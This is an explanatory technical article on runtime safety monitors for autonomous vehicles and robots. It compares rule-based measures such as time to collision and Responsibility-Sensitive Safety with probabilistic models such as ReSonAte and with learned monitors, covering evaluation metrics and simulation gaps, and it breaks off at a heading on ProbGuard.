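# Runtime safety monitors for autonomous systems: learned, rule-based and probabilistic estimates of risk

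## What a runtime safety monitor does and how it can estimate risk

A runtime safety monitor watches an autonomous system, such as a self-driving car, drone or mobile robot, while it operates, and warns or intervenes when danger is near. It usually intervenes by handing control to a simpler, safer fallback behaviour, such as braking, stopping or flying a preset escape manoeuvre. Monitors differ mainly in how they estimate danger. Some compare measurements with limits that engineers set, some compute a probability from an explicit model of events, and some apply a formula that a learning algorithm fitted to the outcomes of earlier runs. Because serious accidents are rare, developers often derive a monitor's parameters from simulation, and these may not be accurate in real operation.

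### Controller, monitor and fallback

In the basic arrangement, a main controller drives or flies the vehicle. A monitor reads some of the same signals, such as sensor data and the vehicle's estimated position and speed, and sometimes the controller's commands. When the monitor detects too much danger, a switch transfers control from the main controller to the fallback. Engineers call this the Simplex architecture, after work by the computer scientist Lui Sha.

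In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with a sorting example. Suppose a programmer has a slow sorting program that has been proved correct and a fast one that nobody can verify. The system runs the fast program, lets it rearrange the items but not alter them, and checks that the result is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow program sorts the items instead. The answer is always correct, even if the fast program makes mistakes.

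A steering command has no simple test of correctness, but the monitor can check whether the vehicle, after carrying out the command, would still be in a state from which the fallback can recover. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. Under the main controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions in which the secondary controller can keep it stable.

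The right moment for an alarm therefore depends on what the fallback can do. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built such a system for a pendulum that a motor must keep balanced upright. They calculated the set of positions and speeds from which a simple controller could still bring the pendulum back. The monitor had to switch from the neural network to this controller before the pendulum left that set. This calculation was impractical for their second machine, a small rover, so they used limits on its motion and its distance from obstacles instead. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes Auto GCAS, which keeps military aircraft from flying into the ground and uses a preset roll and pull as its fallback.

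Simplex is older than today's neural networks, but they fit the role of the untrusted controller well. Their behaviour comes from training data, so engineers have no written specification to check them against. Nesti and colleagues note that they can fail when the input is unlike the training data, when an attacker makes a tiny change to the input, or when the hardware delivers the output late. Formal proofs about neural networks exist, but Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) note in *Synergistic Simplex* that the methods do not scale to the large networks in modern driving software. A monitor is meant to keep these faults from causing harm, without removing them.

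The monitor also needs to know the surroundings, because many errors are harmless. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) gives the example of a car that mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck but still keeps a safe distance from it.

Bansal and colleagues describe an earlier design that could respond to a missed obstacle only with a full stop, and that could substantially slow a vehicle's progress even when the learned software had made no mistake. Stopping on a motorway for no reason may also be dangerous. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) therefore evaluates a monitor by how much it improves safety and how much it reduces availability.

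### Three estimates for one scene

A runtime safety monitor estimates how dangerous a situation is as it happens. For example, a car travelling at 25 metres per second may be 21 metres behind another travelling at 20, so that the gap shrinks by 5 metres every second.

A rule-based monitor compares the gap with a limit, such as 30 metres at this speed, and raises an alarm if the gap is smaller. Real rules calculate the limit from speeds, reaction times and braking power. People define what counts as dangerous, usually after a formal analysis of what could go wrong, and anyone can inspect the whole calculation afterwards. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, say that this works well where a system can measure the relevant quantities and experts can write down the hazards. Camera images are harder, since often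 the only practical way to get a distance or an object's identity from an image is to use another neural network, so people may be able to inspect the rule but not how its input was calculated.

A probabilistic risk model accounts for uncertainty about where the two cars will be. If both keep a constant speed, the predicted gap between them in three seconds is 6 metres. Suppose the engineers assume that the true gap at that time follows a bell curve centred on 6 metres, with a standard deviation of 3 metres. Contact means a gap of zero or less, which is at least two standard deviations below the centre, so its probability is about 2.3%. If they assumed a standard deviation of 2 metres instead, the same predicted gap would give a probability of 0.13%.

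Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, do this in full for two cars on a plane. They put a probability distribution on the other car's position, heading and speed, and add up the probability of every arrangement in which the two cars overlap. Each arrangement also gets a severity s, since a frontal crash and a glancing one differ, and the risk is the expected severity:

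risk = ∫ s(z) p(z) dz, taken over all colliding arrangements z.

To make the sum fast, the method covers each car with overlapping circles that together are slightly larger than the car, so the shapes can only raise the collision probability. This protects against geometric errors but not against errors in the distribution p. People still define danger, here as overlap weighted by severity, but the numbers come from sensor error and predictions of how other drivers move. An engineer can inspect each assumption, change it, and see how much the risk estimate changes.

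A learned monitor estimates risk from labelled examples, so its developers don't have to write down a limit or a distribution. They collect many runs, some of which end in collisions, and label every moment as safe or unsafe. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026), for instance, labelled a moment unsafe if a collision followed within three seconds. The developers then train a neural network to output a score between 0 and 1 that is high for moments labelled unsafe and low for the others. For the two cars above, it might output 0.7, based on the gap, the planned path, the recent braking and anything else in its input.

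People still define danger in this approach through their choice of label, which affects how useful the warnings are. Cheng and colleagues, for example, point out that three seconds of warning may not be enough time to intervene. The scores are based on recorded runs, so they may not account for kinds of accident missing from those runs. An outsider can inspect the label, the data and the record of errors, but it is much harder to find out why the monitor gave a particular score. Dario and colleagues call rules written in terms of a network's internal values opaque and uninformative for system safety.

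The three approaches overlap in practice. Sharifi and colleagues studied an aircraft that must stay within 5 metres of the runway's centreline while taxiing. People set that limit, but a neural network forecasts a probability distribution for the aircraft's future deviation from the centreline. The monitor estimates risk from the worst deviations in that distribution rather than the typical ones. In *Real-time Prediction of Intermediate-Horizon Automotive Collision Risk*, Wulfe, Hartong-Redden and colleagues (2018) generated highway scenes from a probabilistic model and simulated each scene many times to see how often it ended in a collision. They then trained a neural network to predict that frequency directly, because running the simulations inside a moving car would take too long. *ProbGuard*, a monitor that estimates the chance of a future violation, also takes the probabilities in its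 explicit model from simulated driving, so an explicit model can depend on a simulator as heavily as a neural network does.

### Measuring a monitor

Evaluation begins with counting. The table shows invented results for 10,000 moments of driving.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe moments | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe moments | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

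The base rate is the share of moments that are unsafe, here 100 in 10,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of unsafe moments that the monitor flags, 80 in 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of safe moments that the monitor flags, 495 in 9,900, or 5%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, 80 in 575, or about 14%.

Most alarms are false even though the monitor is right on about 95% of all moments. The cause is the base rate. If r is recall, f the false positive rate and b the base rate, then

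precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

If one moment in a thousand is unsafe instead of one in a hundred, the same monitor's precision falls to 1.6%. Recall and the false positive rate alone do not show this drop.

The counts also depend on the threshold, the score above which the monitor raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more unsafe moments but produces more false alarms. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe moment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate, and neither depends on the base rate. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, showed that such curves can therefore mislead readers about reliability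 when one kind of case is much rarer.

Calibration is a separate property, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated monitor gives a 30% chance of collision, a collision follows 30% of the time. Dividing every score by ten would ruin the calibration but leave AUROC unchanged, since the order of the scores stays the same. Conversely, a monitor that returned 1% at every moment in the table would be perfectly calibrated on average but useless, with an AUROC of 0.5.

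### The risk of a moment and the risk of a vehicle

A monitor's score estimates how likely harm is in the next few seconds, given the current sensor readings. Regulators and insurers usually want to know how often the vehicle will crash overall. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan et al., 2025) defines this residual risk as the average failure rate over all the situations the system will meet, weighted by how often each occurs. For aircraft, the paper cites a threshold of one failure per billion flight hours.

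One of these numbers can be good while the other is bad. A very safe car may have a monitor that does little better than chance, and a monitor on a car with weak brakes may predict crashes accurately without preventing them. The two numbers also have different units. With the three-second label, a monitor that scores ten moments per second counts a single collision as about thirty unsafe moments, so the base rate of unsafe moments in its test data is not a crash rate.

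### Three levels of agreement with the world

Simulation can supply either kind of estimate, but both are then subject to the simulation gap. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) define this gap in *When the World Is the Test Suite* as the difference between how a program behaves in simulation and how it behaves on the physical machine. A simulated estimate can be right in some respects and wrong in others.

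The least demanding kind of agreement is in ranking, where what looks more dangerous in simulation is also more dangerous in reality. A simulator can have many errors and still rank situations correctly. If its brakes are all a little too strong, it will produce too few crashes everywhere, but wet roads will probably still come out worse than dry ones. Ranking can still fail, however. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared the success rates of five learned robot controllers, rather than a monitor's scores, on nine tabletop tasks in three simulators and on a real arm. The rank correlation between simulation and reality, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, averaged 0.40, 0.58 and 0.70 for the three simulators. These figures are rough because there were only five controllers, but none of the simulators was close to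 perfect. A monitor's AUROC also depends on the mix of cases in the test. A test full of obviously safe moments, such as a car on an empty road, makes any monitor look better at ranking than it would in heavy traffic.

Agreement in alarm and miss rates is a stricter requirement than agreement in ranking, because the scores must also fall on the correct side of a fixed threshold. Suppose engineers set the threshold at 0.6 because 5% of safe simulated moments score higher. If noise in the real sensors raises every score by 0.1, the ranking stays the same, but every safe moment that used to score between 0.5 and 0.6 now sets off an alarm. Evidence that rankings agree therefore doesn't show that alarm and miss rates agree. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), a benchmark that checks whether simulation picks the better of two robot controllers, explicitly does not claim that absolute success rates match.

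Absolute probabilities are even harder to carry over from a simulator to the road, because they must be corrected for the true base rate of dangerous situations. Recall is measured only on unsafe moments and the false positive rate only on safe ones, so both can carry over even if the simulator contains far too many dangerous situations. This excess is often deliberate. Wulfe and colleagues, for example, oversampled dangerous scenes because ordinary traffic would have given them almost no collisions to learn from.

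The same rarity makes absolute probabilities hard to check against real driving. Wulfe and colleagues put the American collision rate at about two per million vehicle miles. At that rate, a fleet would have to drive about 50 million miles to record a hundred collisions, which is enough to estimate one overall crash rate to within roughly 20%. Testing a monitor's calibration requires dividing those hundred collisions among the levels of risk the monitor predicted, which leaves fewer for estimating the crash rate at each level.

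## Fixed rules for safe driving: time to collision and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Time to collision is one of the oldest measures of danger in traffic. It is the time until two road users would touch if both kept their present speed and direction. For two cars in one lane, it equals the gap divided by the closing speed:

TTC = gap / (v_r − v_f)

Here v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f is the speed of the front car. For the two cars in the earlier example, which are 21 metres apart and closing at 5 metres per second, the time to collision is 4.2 seconds. A monitor might raise an alarm when this time falls below 2 seconds.

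*Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) traces the time-to-collision measure to work by Hayward in 1972. It notes that such measures need little computation and no training data, and have a clear physical meaning, but can become unreliable when road users accelerate, steer or react to one another.

When two cars travel at the same speed, their closing speed is zero, so the time to collision is infinite even if they are only 2 metres apart. It starts to fall only when the front car brakes, which may be too late. Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second with a gap of 30 metres, and the front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared (m/s²). The time to collision drops below 2 seconds about 1.4 seconds later, when 22 metres remain. If the rear car then takes half a second to react and brakes just as hard, it needs a gap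 of about 30 metres to avoid a crash.

### How RSS calculates a safe distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, deals with this case by requiring a car to keep enough distance to stop safely if the car in front brakes suddenly. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a driver-assistance and self-driving technology company, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They wanted a mathematical version of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. RSS turns five common-sense rules into formulas: do not hit the car in front, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, be careful where visibility is poor, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

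The formula for following another car describes a worst case. The front car suddenly brakes at b_f, the hardest braking the rule allows for. The rear car takes a reaction time ρ to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at a modest rate b_r, which is lower than b_f. The gap must be large enough that the cars don't touch before both have stopped.

A car that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v takes v/b seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, so it travels v²/(2b). The rear car first covers some distance while reacting, and by then its speed may have risen to v_r + ρa. Its total travel minus the front car's stopping distance is the gap it needs:

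d_min = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + ρa)² / (2b_r) − v_f² / (2b_f)

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. The table applies the formula to two cars travelling at 20 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 3 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car.

| Part of the distance | Formula | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Travel during the reaction time at the present speed | v_r ρ | 10.0 |
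| Extra travel from accelerating during that time | ½aρ² | 0.4 |
| Rear car's braking distance, now from 21.5 m/s | (v_r + ρa)² / (2b_r) | 57.8 |
| Front car's braking distance, subtracted | v_f² / (2b_f) | −25.0 |
| Safe distance | d_min | 43.2 |

Comparing where the cars stop is enough, because in this worst case the front car brakes harder than the rear one. After their speeds become equal, the front car is slower, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

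At a gap of 30 metres, the time to collision is infinite, so a monitor based on it raises no alarm, while RSS classes the situation as dangerous because the gap is 13 metres too short. The cars will not collide if the front car keeps its speed, but they will if it brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car responds only as well as the formula assumes. The size of the shortfall also depends on how hard the rear car is assumed to brake. If it could brake at 8 m/s², it would need a gap of only about 14 metres.

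A time-to-collision rule can also raise an alarm when RSS counts the situation as safe. A car moving at 5 m/s towards a stationary one 9 metres ahead has a time to collision of 1.8 seconds, which would set off an alarm with a 2-second limit. With the same parameters as before, RSS requires a gap of only 8.2 metres.

### What RSS guarantees

A safe distance prevents crashes only if the rear car responds when the gap becomes too short. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this the proper response. During the reaction time, the rear car may accelerate at no more than a. After that, it must brake at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped, and it must not set off again while the gap is unsafe.

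The proof covers each dangerous situation in turn. When a gap first becomes unsafe, it is still just long enough for the rear car to stop in time, so the proper response leads to either a safe gap or a standstill without a collision. The next dangerous situation therefore also begins from a safe state, and the same argument applies throughout the journey. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms the result for motion along the lane using KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete control decisions.

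Cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthways and sideways, so RSS has a similar safe distance for sideways movement. The distance that became unsafe last determines the proper response. For example, if two cars in neighbouring lanes are already too close lengthways and one drifts towards the other, the drifting car must stop moving sideways. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if every car on a multi-lane road responds properly, no two cars will collide.

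A car that follows the RSS rules may still be in a crash if another driver breaks them. RSS requires the car to brake or swerve if this would prevent the collision without causing another, but such a manoeuvre may not exist. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car that is surrounded by others on a motorway and cannot stop them from hitting it. Because nobody can promise that a car will avoid every accident, they aim for one that never causes an accident.

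The guarantee for following another car also assumes that the front car does not reverse or brake harder than b_f, that the rear car reacts within ρ and brakes at b_r or harder, and that the monitor measures the gap and the speeds correctly. If a wet road reduced the rear car's braking from 4 to 3 m/s² while the front car could still manage 8, the safe distance would rise from 43 to 62 metres. A car that kept to 43 metres would then have no guarantee, even though its monitor showed no danger.

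### Caution and traffic flow

More cautious parameters make these assumptions more likely to hold, but they lengthen the gaps between cars. The next table changes one parameter at a time in the example above. The last column shows how many cars an hour one lane could carry if each was 5 metres long and all kept exactly the safe distance at 20 m/s.

| Change | Safe distance | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
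| None | 43 m | 1,500 |
| Reaction time of 1 second | 63 m | 1,060 |
| Front car can stop instantly | 68 m | 980 |
| Front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s² | 35 m | 1,810 |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 24 m | 2,490 |

If the rule assumed that the front car could stop instantly, the rear car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as a stationary obstacle. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that this would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to choose reasonable values for the rule's parameters, which could differ between human and robotic drivers, and between dry, wet and icy roads. Better brakes and faster reactions in the rear car shorten the safe distance without requiring riskier assumptions about other drivers.

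### Why its designers preferred a rule

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose a rule partly because they thought neither road tests nor simulation could show that a vehicle was safe enough. They put the risk of a fatal accident at about one in a million per hour of human driving and wanted self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer. At an average of 30 miles per hour, testing whether a car met that target would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and any change to the software would require another 30 billion.

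Simulated miles are cheaper, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that checking the simulator is as hard as checking the car. Suppose a simulator predicts one driving program's accident rate almost perfectly. Developers then replace the program with another that very occasionally behaves oddly, which confuses human drivers and causes crashes. If the simulated drivers aren't confused in the same way, the simulator will miss these crashes, even though its estimate for the old program was accurate.

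The example proves that accuracy for one program does not guarantee accuracy for the next, but experiments are needed to measure how large the error usually is. RSS also still requires real data on how hard drivers brake and how quickly a particular car reacts. Sensor errors need separate testing, for which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed using on the order of 100,000 hours of recorded driving data.

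### Rules in current standards

Regulators already use fixed rules to decide which crashes an automated car must be able to avoid. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer and control speed within a lane. Alms and colleagues describe its three test scenarios: another car cuts in, the car in front leaves the lane and reveals another ahead, or the car in front brakes. The regulation also sets a minimum following distance.

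When another car cuts in, the regulation uses time to collision to limit what the system has to handle, not as a probability of a crash. According to the text on the legal site Lexploria, the requirement applies if the other car keeps its speed, its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, and the gap corresponds to a time to collision that the regulation calculates from the difference in speed.

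The engineering association IEEE has a standard, 2846, for the assumptions behind models like RSS. It lists the minimum set of assumptions about what other road users might reasonably be expected to do in various scenarios. IEEE's working group describes the standard as technology neutral, so developers don't have to use the RSS formula. The standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction, or guarantee that the whole system is safe. An amendment adds more scenarios and road users, according to IEEE's *May 2026 Status Report* (2026). The report lists NVIDIA, Waymo, Zoox and Aurora among the group's voting members.

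The newest international rules rely less on formulas. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted its first regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. A manufacturer must present a safety case, a documented argument that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. Minutes on GlobalAutoRegs describe the draft as relying more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human, and UN News (2026) adds that virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria. A proof about following distance could support the safety case but would cover only part of what the manufacturer has to show.

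### Do the rules predict crashes?

In *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (October 2026), Luo, Jiang and colleagues tested how well RSS, time to collision and several other measures distinguish drives that end in a crash from drives that don't. They used 8,279 four-second windows from DeepAccident, a collection of simulated traffic scenes. About 20% of the windows contained a collision, far more than in ordinary traffic. They also tested their own measure, FutureRisk, after training it on 4,967 of the windows. The results below come from 1,656 windows they had held back.

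| Measure | Information used | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| RSS | Current speeds and gap | 0.529 |
| Forward time to collision | Current motion, projected ahead | 0.685 |
| FutureRisk | The recorded motion over the whole window | 0.793 |

RSS did little better than chance. Luo and colleagues also report that the area under its precision-recall curve, which averages precision over different levels of recall, was 0.199. Random scores would achieve about the same when 20% of cases are crashes. The researchers think RSS's safe distance is too conservative and takes too little account of the scene.

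FutureRisk bases its risk score partly on a physical formula and partly on neural networks. The formula estimates how much time a driver needs to avoid a crash by adding the reaction time, the closing speed divided by the available braking, and a margin for uncertainty. A network can adjust this estimate by at most a factor of two, so 2 seconds can become anything from 1 to 4. Another network estimates when a collision or sharp evasive manoeuvre will occur, and a final correction, also limited in size, adjusts the combined score.

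FutureRisk's score of 0.793 does not show how well a car could warn of danger on the road, because FutureRisk uses the recorded movements of all the vehicles over the full four seconds, including what happened after the moment of danger. Luo and colleagues state that it is "not an online predictor". It also had the advantage of training on the same kind of data. GSSM, a learned measure trained on ordinary driving, scored only 0.567 on these windows without retraining.

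Time to collision scored 0.646 when it used the same recorded movements, lower than when it only projected the current motion, so knowing the future did not by itself guarantee a better score. The comparison more relevant to a monitor is between RSS and the forward version of time to collision, which only projects current motion, because neither uses later events or needs training. Forward time to collision clearly ranked these simulated cases better. The gap may differ elsewhere, since RSS scored 0.662 on Bench2Drive, a second dataset, where Luo and colleagues had to infer collisions from overlaps between the vehicles' outlines.

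A good defence of RSS is that its designers did not build it to predict crashes. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets it as a set of obligations and permissions under which a car must not drive aggressively but may drive assertively. A driver who stays 30 metres behind another car at 20 m/s breaks the rule in the example above whether or not the front car brakes. Most such breaches end without a crash, so an accurate measure of improper driving can still predict collisions poorly.

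A cautious rule can have a very low AUROC even if it misses no crashes. A yes-or-no alarm that went off before every crash but also in 94% of the safe windows would have an AUROC of 0.53. It would be of little use for deciding when to make an emergency stop, but it could still be a sensible limit on how closely a car should normally follow another.

The results for windows without a collision give this defence some support. Luo and colleagues compared each score with how hard the vehicles braked or swerved. On DeepAccident, RSS had the highest rank correlation of all the measures, 0.363, compared with 0.276 for FutureRisk. RSS therefore contained some information about close calls even though it barely predicted crashes. On Bench2Drive, however, FutureRisk had a higher correlation than RSS, 0.436 compared with 0.295.

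The defence is weaker when engineers use RSS as an alarm, as Cheng and colleagues did when they compared it with EvoEye, their monitor trained on simulated crashes. An alarm has to separate dangerous moments from harmless ones, whatever the rule was designed for. To do this better, Li, Zhong and colleagues trained a model to rank moments by danger. On recordings of real crashes and near-crashes, it gave earlier and more precise warnings than existing measures based on motion, prediction or unusual behaviour.

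### A classical safety stack beside a learned driver

Fixed rules remain useful in cars whose main driving software is a neural network. In 2026, the chipmaker NVIDIA and Mercedes-Benz put such a design into production in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. NVIDIA says that a learned system handles the core driving while separate conventional software, called a classical safety stack, runs in parallel and provides guardrails. The learned system is end-to-end, going from sensor data to a driving plan without separate hand-designed stages. Marco Pavone, who leads NVIDIA's autonomous vehicle research, said in the company's announcement of its Halos safety system that this rules out the traditional method of designing and verifying each part separately.

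The arrangement resembles Simplex, with the learned system as the main controller and the classical stack as the fallback. According to TechInformed, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the CES trade show in 2026 that when confidence is low, a "policy and safety evaluator" returns control to "a simpler, safer guardrail system". This suggests that the car may switch when the learned system is unsure, as well as when a measured distance is too short. A system can be confident and wrong, so the two triggers would not always catch the same errors.

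NVIDIA describes the guardrails as deterministic, rule-based functions, and lists automatic emergency braking and collision warning among the features of its safety software. It also says that the classical stack provides redundancy in both sensing and planning. A rule for following distance fails if its measurement of the gap is wrong, and a second perception system may catch an error in the first. The company's descriptions of its design do not measure how often the evaluator switches or how often it is right to do so.

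In *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin* (October 2026), La Rocco reported that the system was level 2, so the driver must also supervise it at all times. It had already launched in China and North America. On an earlier test drive in California, he found that it waited longer than necessary and left gaps in traffic unused. In Berlin, it once turned right so briskly that a cyclist had to swerve around the car. A passenger's account cannot show which of the two stacks was in control at that moment.

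## Explicit probability models: ReSonAte's bow-tie diagrams and ProbGuard's Markov chains

A fixed rule can show that a car is too close to the one ahead, but not how likely a crash is. RSS, for example, requires the same gap whether drivers on a road brake hard once a day or once a year. An explicit probability model can take that frequency into account.

A bow-tie diagram traces the steps from a cause to an accident and gives the probability that the system stops the danger at each step. A Markov chain divides behaviour into a limited number of states and gives the probability of moving from one to another. People choose the events or states in both models, but the probabilities usually come from recorded runs, often in a simulator.

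### How a bow-tie diagram gives a collision rate

Safety engineers mostly use bow-tie diagrams to illustrate how accidents could happen. *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) turns the diagram into a calculation that a vehicle can repeat as it drives. The table shows the parts of the paper's diagram for a simulated car.

| Part | In the car example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Obstructions in the road |
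| Threats | A pedestrian crosses, or another vehicle is in the way |
| Preventive barrier | The learned driving software slows the car in time |
| Top event | The car approaches an obstruction at an unsafe speed |
| Recovery barrier | Emergency braking overrides the learned software |
| Consequence | A collision |

A bow-tie diagram is named for its shape, because several threats lead into the top event and several consequences can lead out of it. The emergency brake is itself a rule-based monitor that acts when the car's stopping distance is longer than the distance the radar measures.

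Each threat has a frequency and each barrier has a probability of success. Both can depend on the current state s, which includes faults in the vehicle, the weather, and the output of detectors for problems such as a blurred camera. For the car, the collision rate is

λ(s) = [f₁(s)(1 − p₁(s)) + f₂(s)(1 − p₂(s))] × (1 − p₃(s))

Here f₁ and f₂ are the frequencies of the two threats, p₁ and p₂ are the chances that the learned software deals with each, and p₃ is the chance that emergency braking works. If conditions stay the same for a time t, the probability of at least one collision is

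P = 1 − exp(−λt)

Suppose a delivery robot meets 0.02 threats per minute and its only barrier fails 10% of the time. Its collision rate is then 0.002 per minute, which gives a 2% chance of a collision over ten minutes. If fog raises the barrier's failure rate to 50%, the collision rate rises to 0.01 per minute and the chance of a collision over ten minutes rises to 9.5%.

This estimate describes the driving conditions more than the scene in front of the vehicle. In the car example, the frequency of pedestrians is an average, so λ does not jump when one steps into the road, but it does rise when heavy rain starts or a camera fails. The estimate is therefore better suited to deciding whether the car should keep driving than when it should brake. Hartsell and colleagues suggest stopping the car, or bringing an underwater vehicle to the surface, when the risk exceeds a set limit.

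### Where ReSonAte's probabilities come from

To measure how well the learned software dealt with other vehicles, Hartsell and colleagues ran 300 scenes in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Each scene contained one vehicle in the car's path and no other threat, while the weather and camera faults varied. If the barrier worked in w of n scenes with a particular fault, the estimated probability of success was

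p = (w + 1) / (n + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession, which avoids estimates of exactly 0 or 1 after a few runs. Hartsell and colleagues assumed that the results for vehicles also applied to pedestrians.

They used a similar method for emergency braking, with the results below. Precipitation is a percentage of the simulator's maximum.

| Precipitation | Emergency braking succeeds |
|---|---|
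| Up to 20% | 83.3% |
| 20–40% | 70.0% |
| 40–60% | 71.4% |
| 60–80% | 4.2% |
| Above 80% | 5.6% |

Between the third row and the fourth, the chance that the brakes fail rises from 29% to 96%, which more than triples the estimated collision rate. The rise occurs because noise in the simulated radar increases with rain. If a real radar lost accuracy more gradually, or at a different level of rain, the table would be wrong even if the diagram were right. The estimates may also come from few runs. Laplace's rule gives a success rate of 4.2% after no successes in 22 runs and 5.6% after none in 16, so the apparent improvement in the heaviest rain is probably not real.

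Combining several faults requires an assumption. The learned software's success depends on six yes-or-no detectors, for blur and blockage on each of three cameras, and on a score for how unusual the images look. Six detectors have 64 possible combinations, so 300 scenes provide fewer than five for each. Hartsell and colleagues instead estimated the effect of each factor separately and multiplied the effects:

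p(s) = p × (p₁/p) × (p₂/p) × …

In this formula, p is the overall success rate and p₁, p₂ and so on are the success rates given each factor alone. For example, if the overall rate is 40% and blur on either of two cameras reduces it to 30%, the formula gives 22.5% when both are blurred. The true figure could be much lower if the software needs at least one clear camera to work.

The model also assumes that barriers fail independently in any given state. A shared cause, such as rain, violates this assumption only if the engineers leave its effect out of the model. Two barriers that each fail 10% of the time will both fail 1% of the time if they are independent, but 10% of the time if the same loss of power causes every failure of both.

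### ReSonAte's tests on a car and an underwater vehicle

Hartsell and colleagues tested the collision rates on 608 one-minute drives in CARLA, with varied weather, bright light and camera faults. The next table compares the average estimate with the average number of collisions in six scenes, each run 20 times.

| Scene | Hartsell and colleagues' estimate, per minute | Observed collisions, per minute |
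|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1.15 | 1.05 |
| 6 | 1.96 | 1.67 |

The ranking is nearly perfect and the absolute rates are fairly close. But across all the drives, ReSonAte overestimated the higher risks. A straight line fitted to the results predicts about 1.8 collisions when ReSonAte estimates 3.

Hartsell and colleagues also compared their changing estimates with a constant rate of 0.829 collisions per minute, the average they observed afterwards. The changing estimates fitted the data better, with a log likelihood of −709.8 compared with −740.7. Spread over 608 drives, that difference means the changing estimates made the outcome of a typical drive about 5% more probable. The improvement is modest partly because collisions are random even when the rate is known exactly.

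These results show that two sets of drives in the same simulator agree, so they do not measure the simulation gap. The car also crashed exceptionally often. Even if it had travelled at 60 miles per hour, it would have had about 0.8 collisions per mile, some 400,000 times the American rate of two per million miles. Hartsell and colleagues acknowledge that random sampling worked because their prototypes crashed often, and that a more refined vehicle would need a search aimed at rare combinations of faults and bad weather.

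The calculation took 0.3 milliseconds, but the detectors that supply its inputs lengthened each cycle of the driving software from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds. Most of the increase came from a neural network that recognises unusual images.

The second test used a simulated underwater vehicle that followed a pipeline and avoided obstacles. An obstacle within 30 metres counted as a threat, and one within 5 metres as the top event. Hartsell and colleagues estimated the probabilities from 350 simulations. In the run they describe, one thruster fell to 60% efficiency after 45 seconds, and the estimated chance of a collision rose to 25%. When the vehicle redistributed the work among its thrusters, the estimate fell to 15%. It makes sense that the estimate rose and then fell, but Hartsell and colleagues had not yet checked the percentages against how often collisions occurred over many runs.

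A later study gives some reason to doubt the absolute values of ReSonAte's risk estimates. In *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, Ramakrishna, Luo and colleagues (2022) used ReSonAte to search for dangerous driving scenes in CARLA. They scored each scene by adding its estimated collision rate to a penalty for offences such as running a red light. Scenes that scored above 0.65, the 95th percentile of their calibration scenes, counted as high-risk. Of the scenes their best search method produced, 92% were high-risk, but so were 66% of randomly sampled scenes. If the new scenes had resembled the calibration scenes, only about 5% of the random ones should have scored that high.

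Few of the high-risk scenes led to offences. Ramakrishna and colleagues attribute this to the learned software having had enough training and the emergency brake working well. But both are barriers in the bow-tie diagram, so accurate success probabilities would already have lowered the estimated risk. Their penalty did not include collisions, so the small number of offences is only indirect evidence that the collision estimates were too high.

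### How ProbGuard calculates the chance of staying safe

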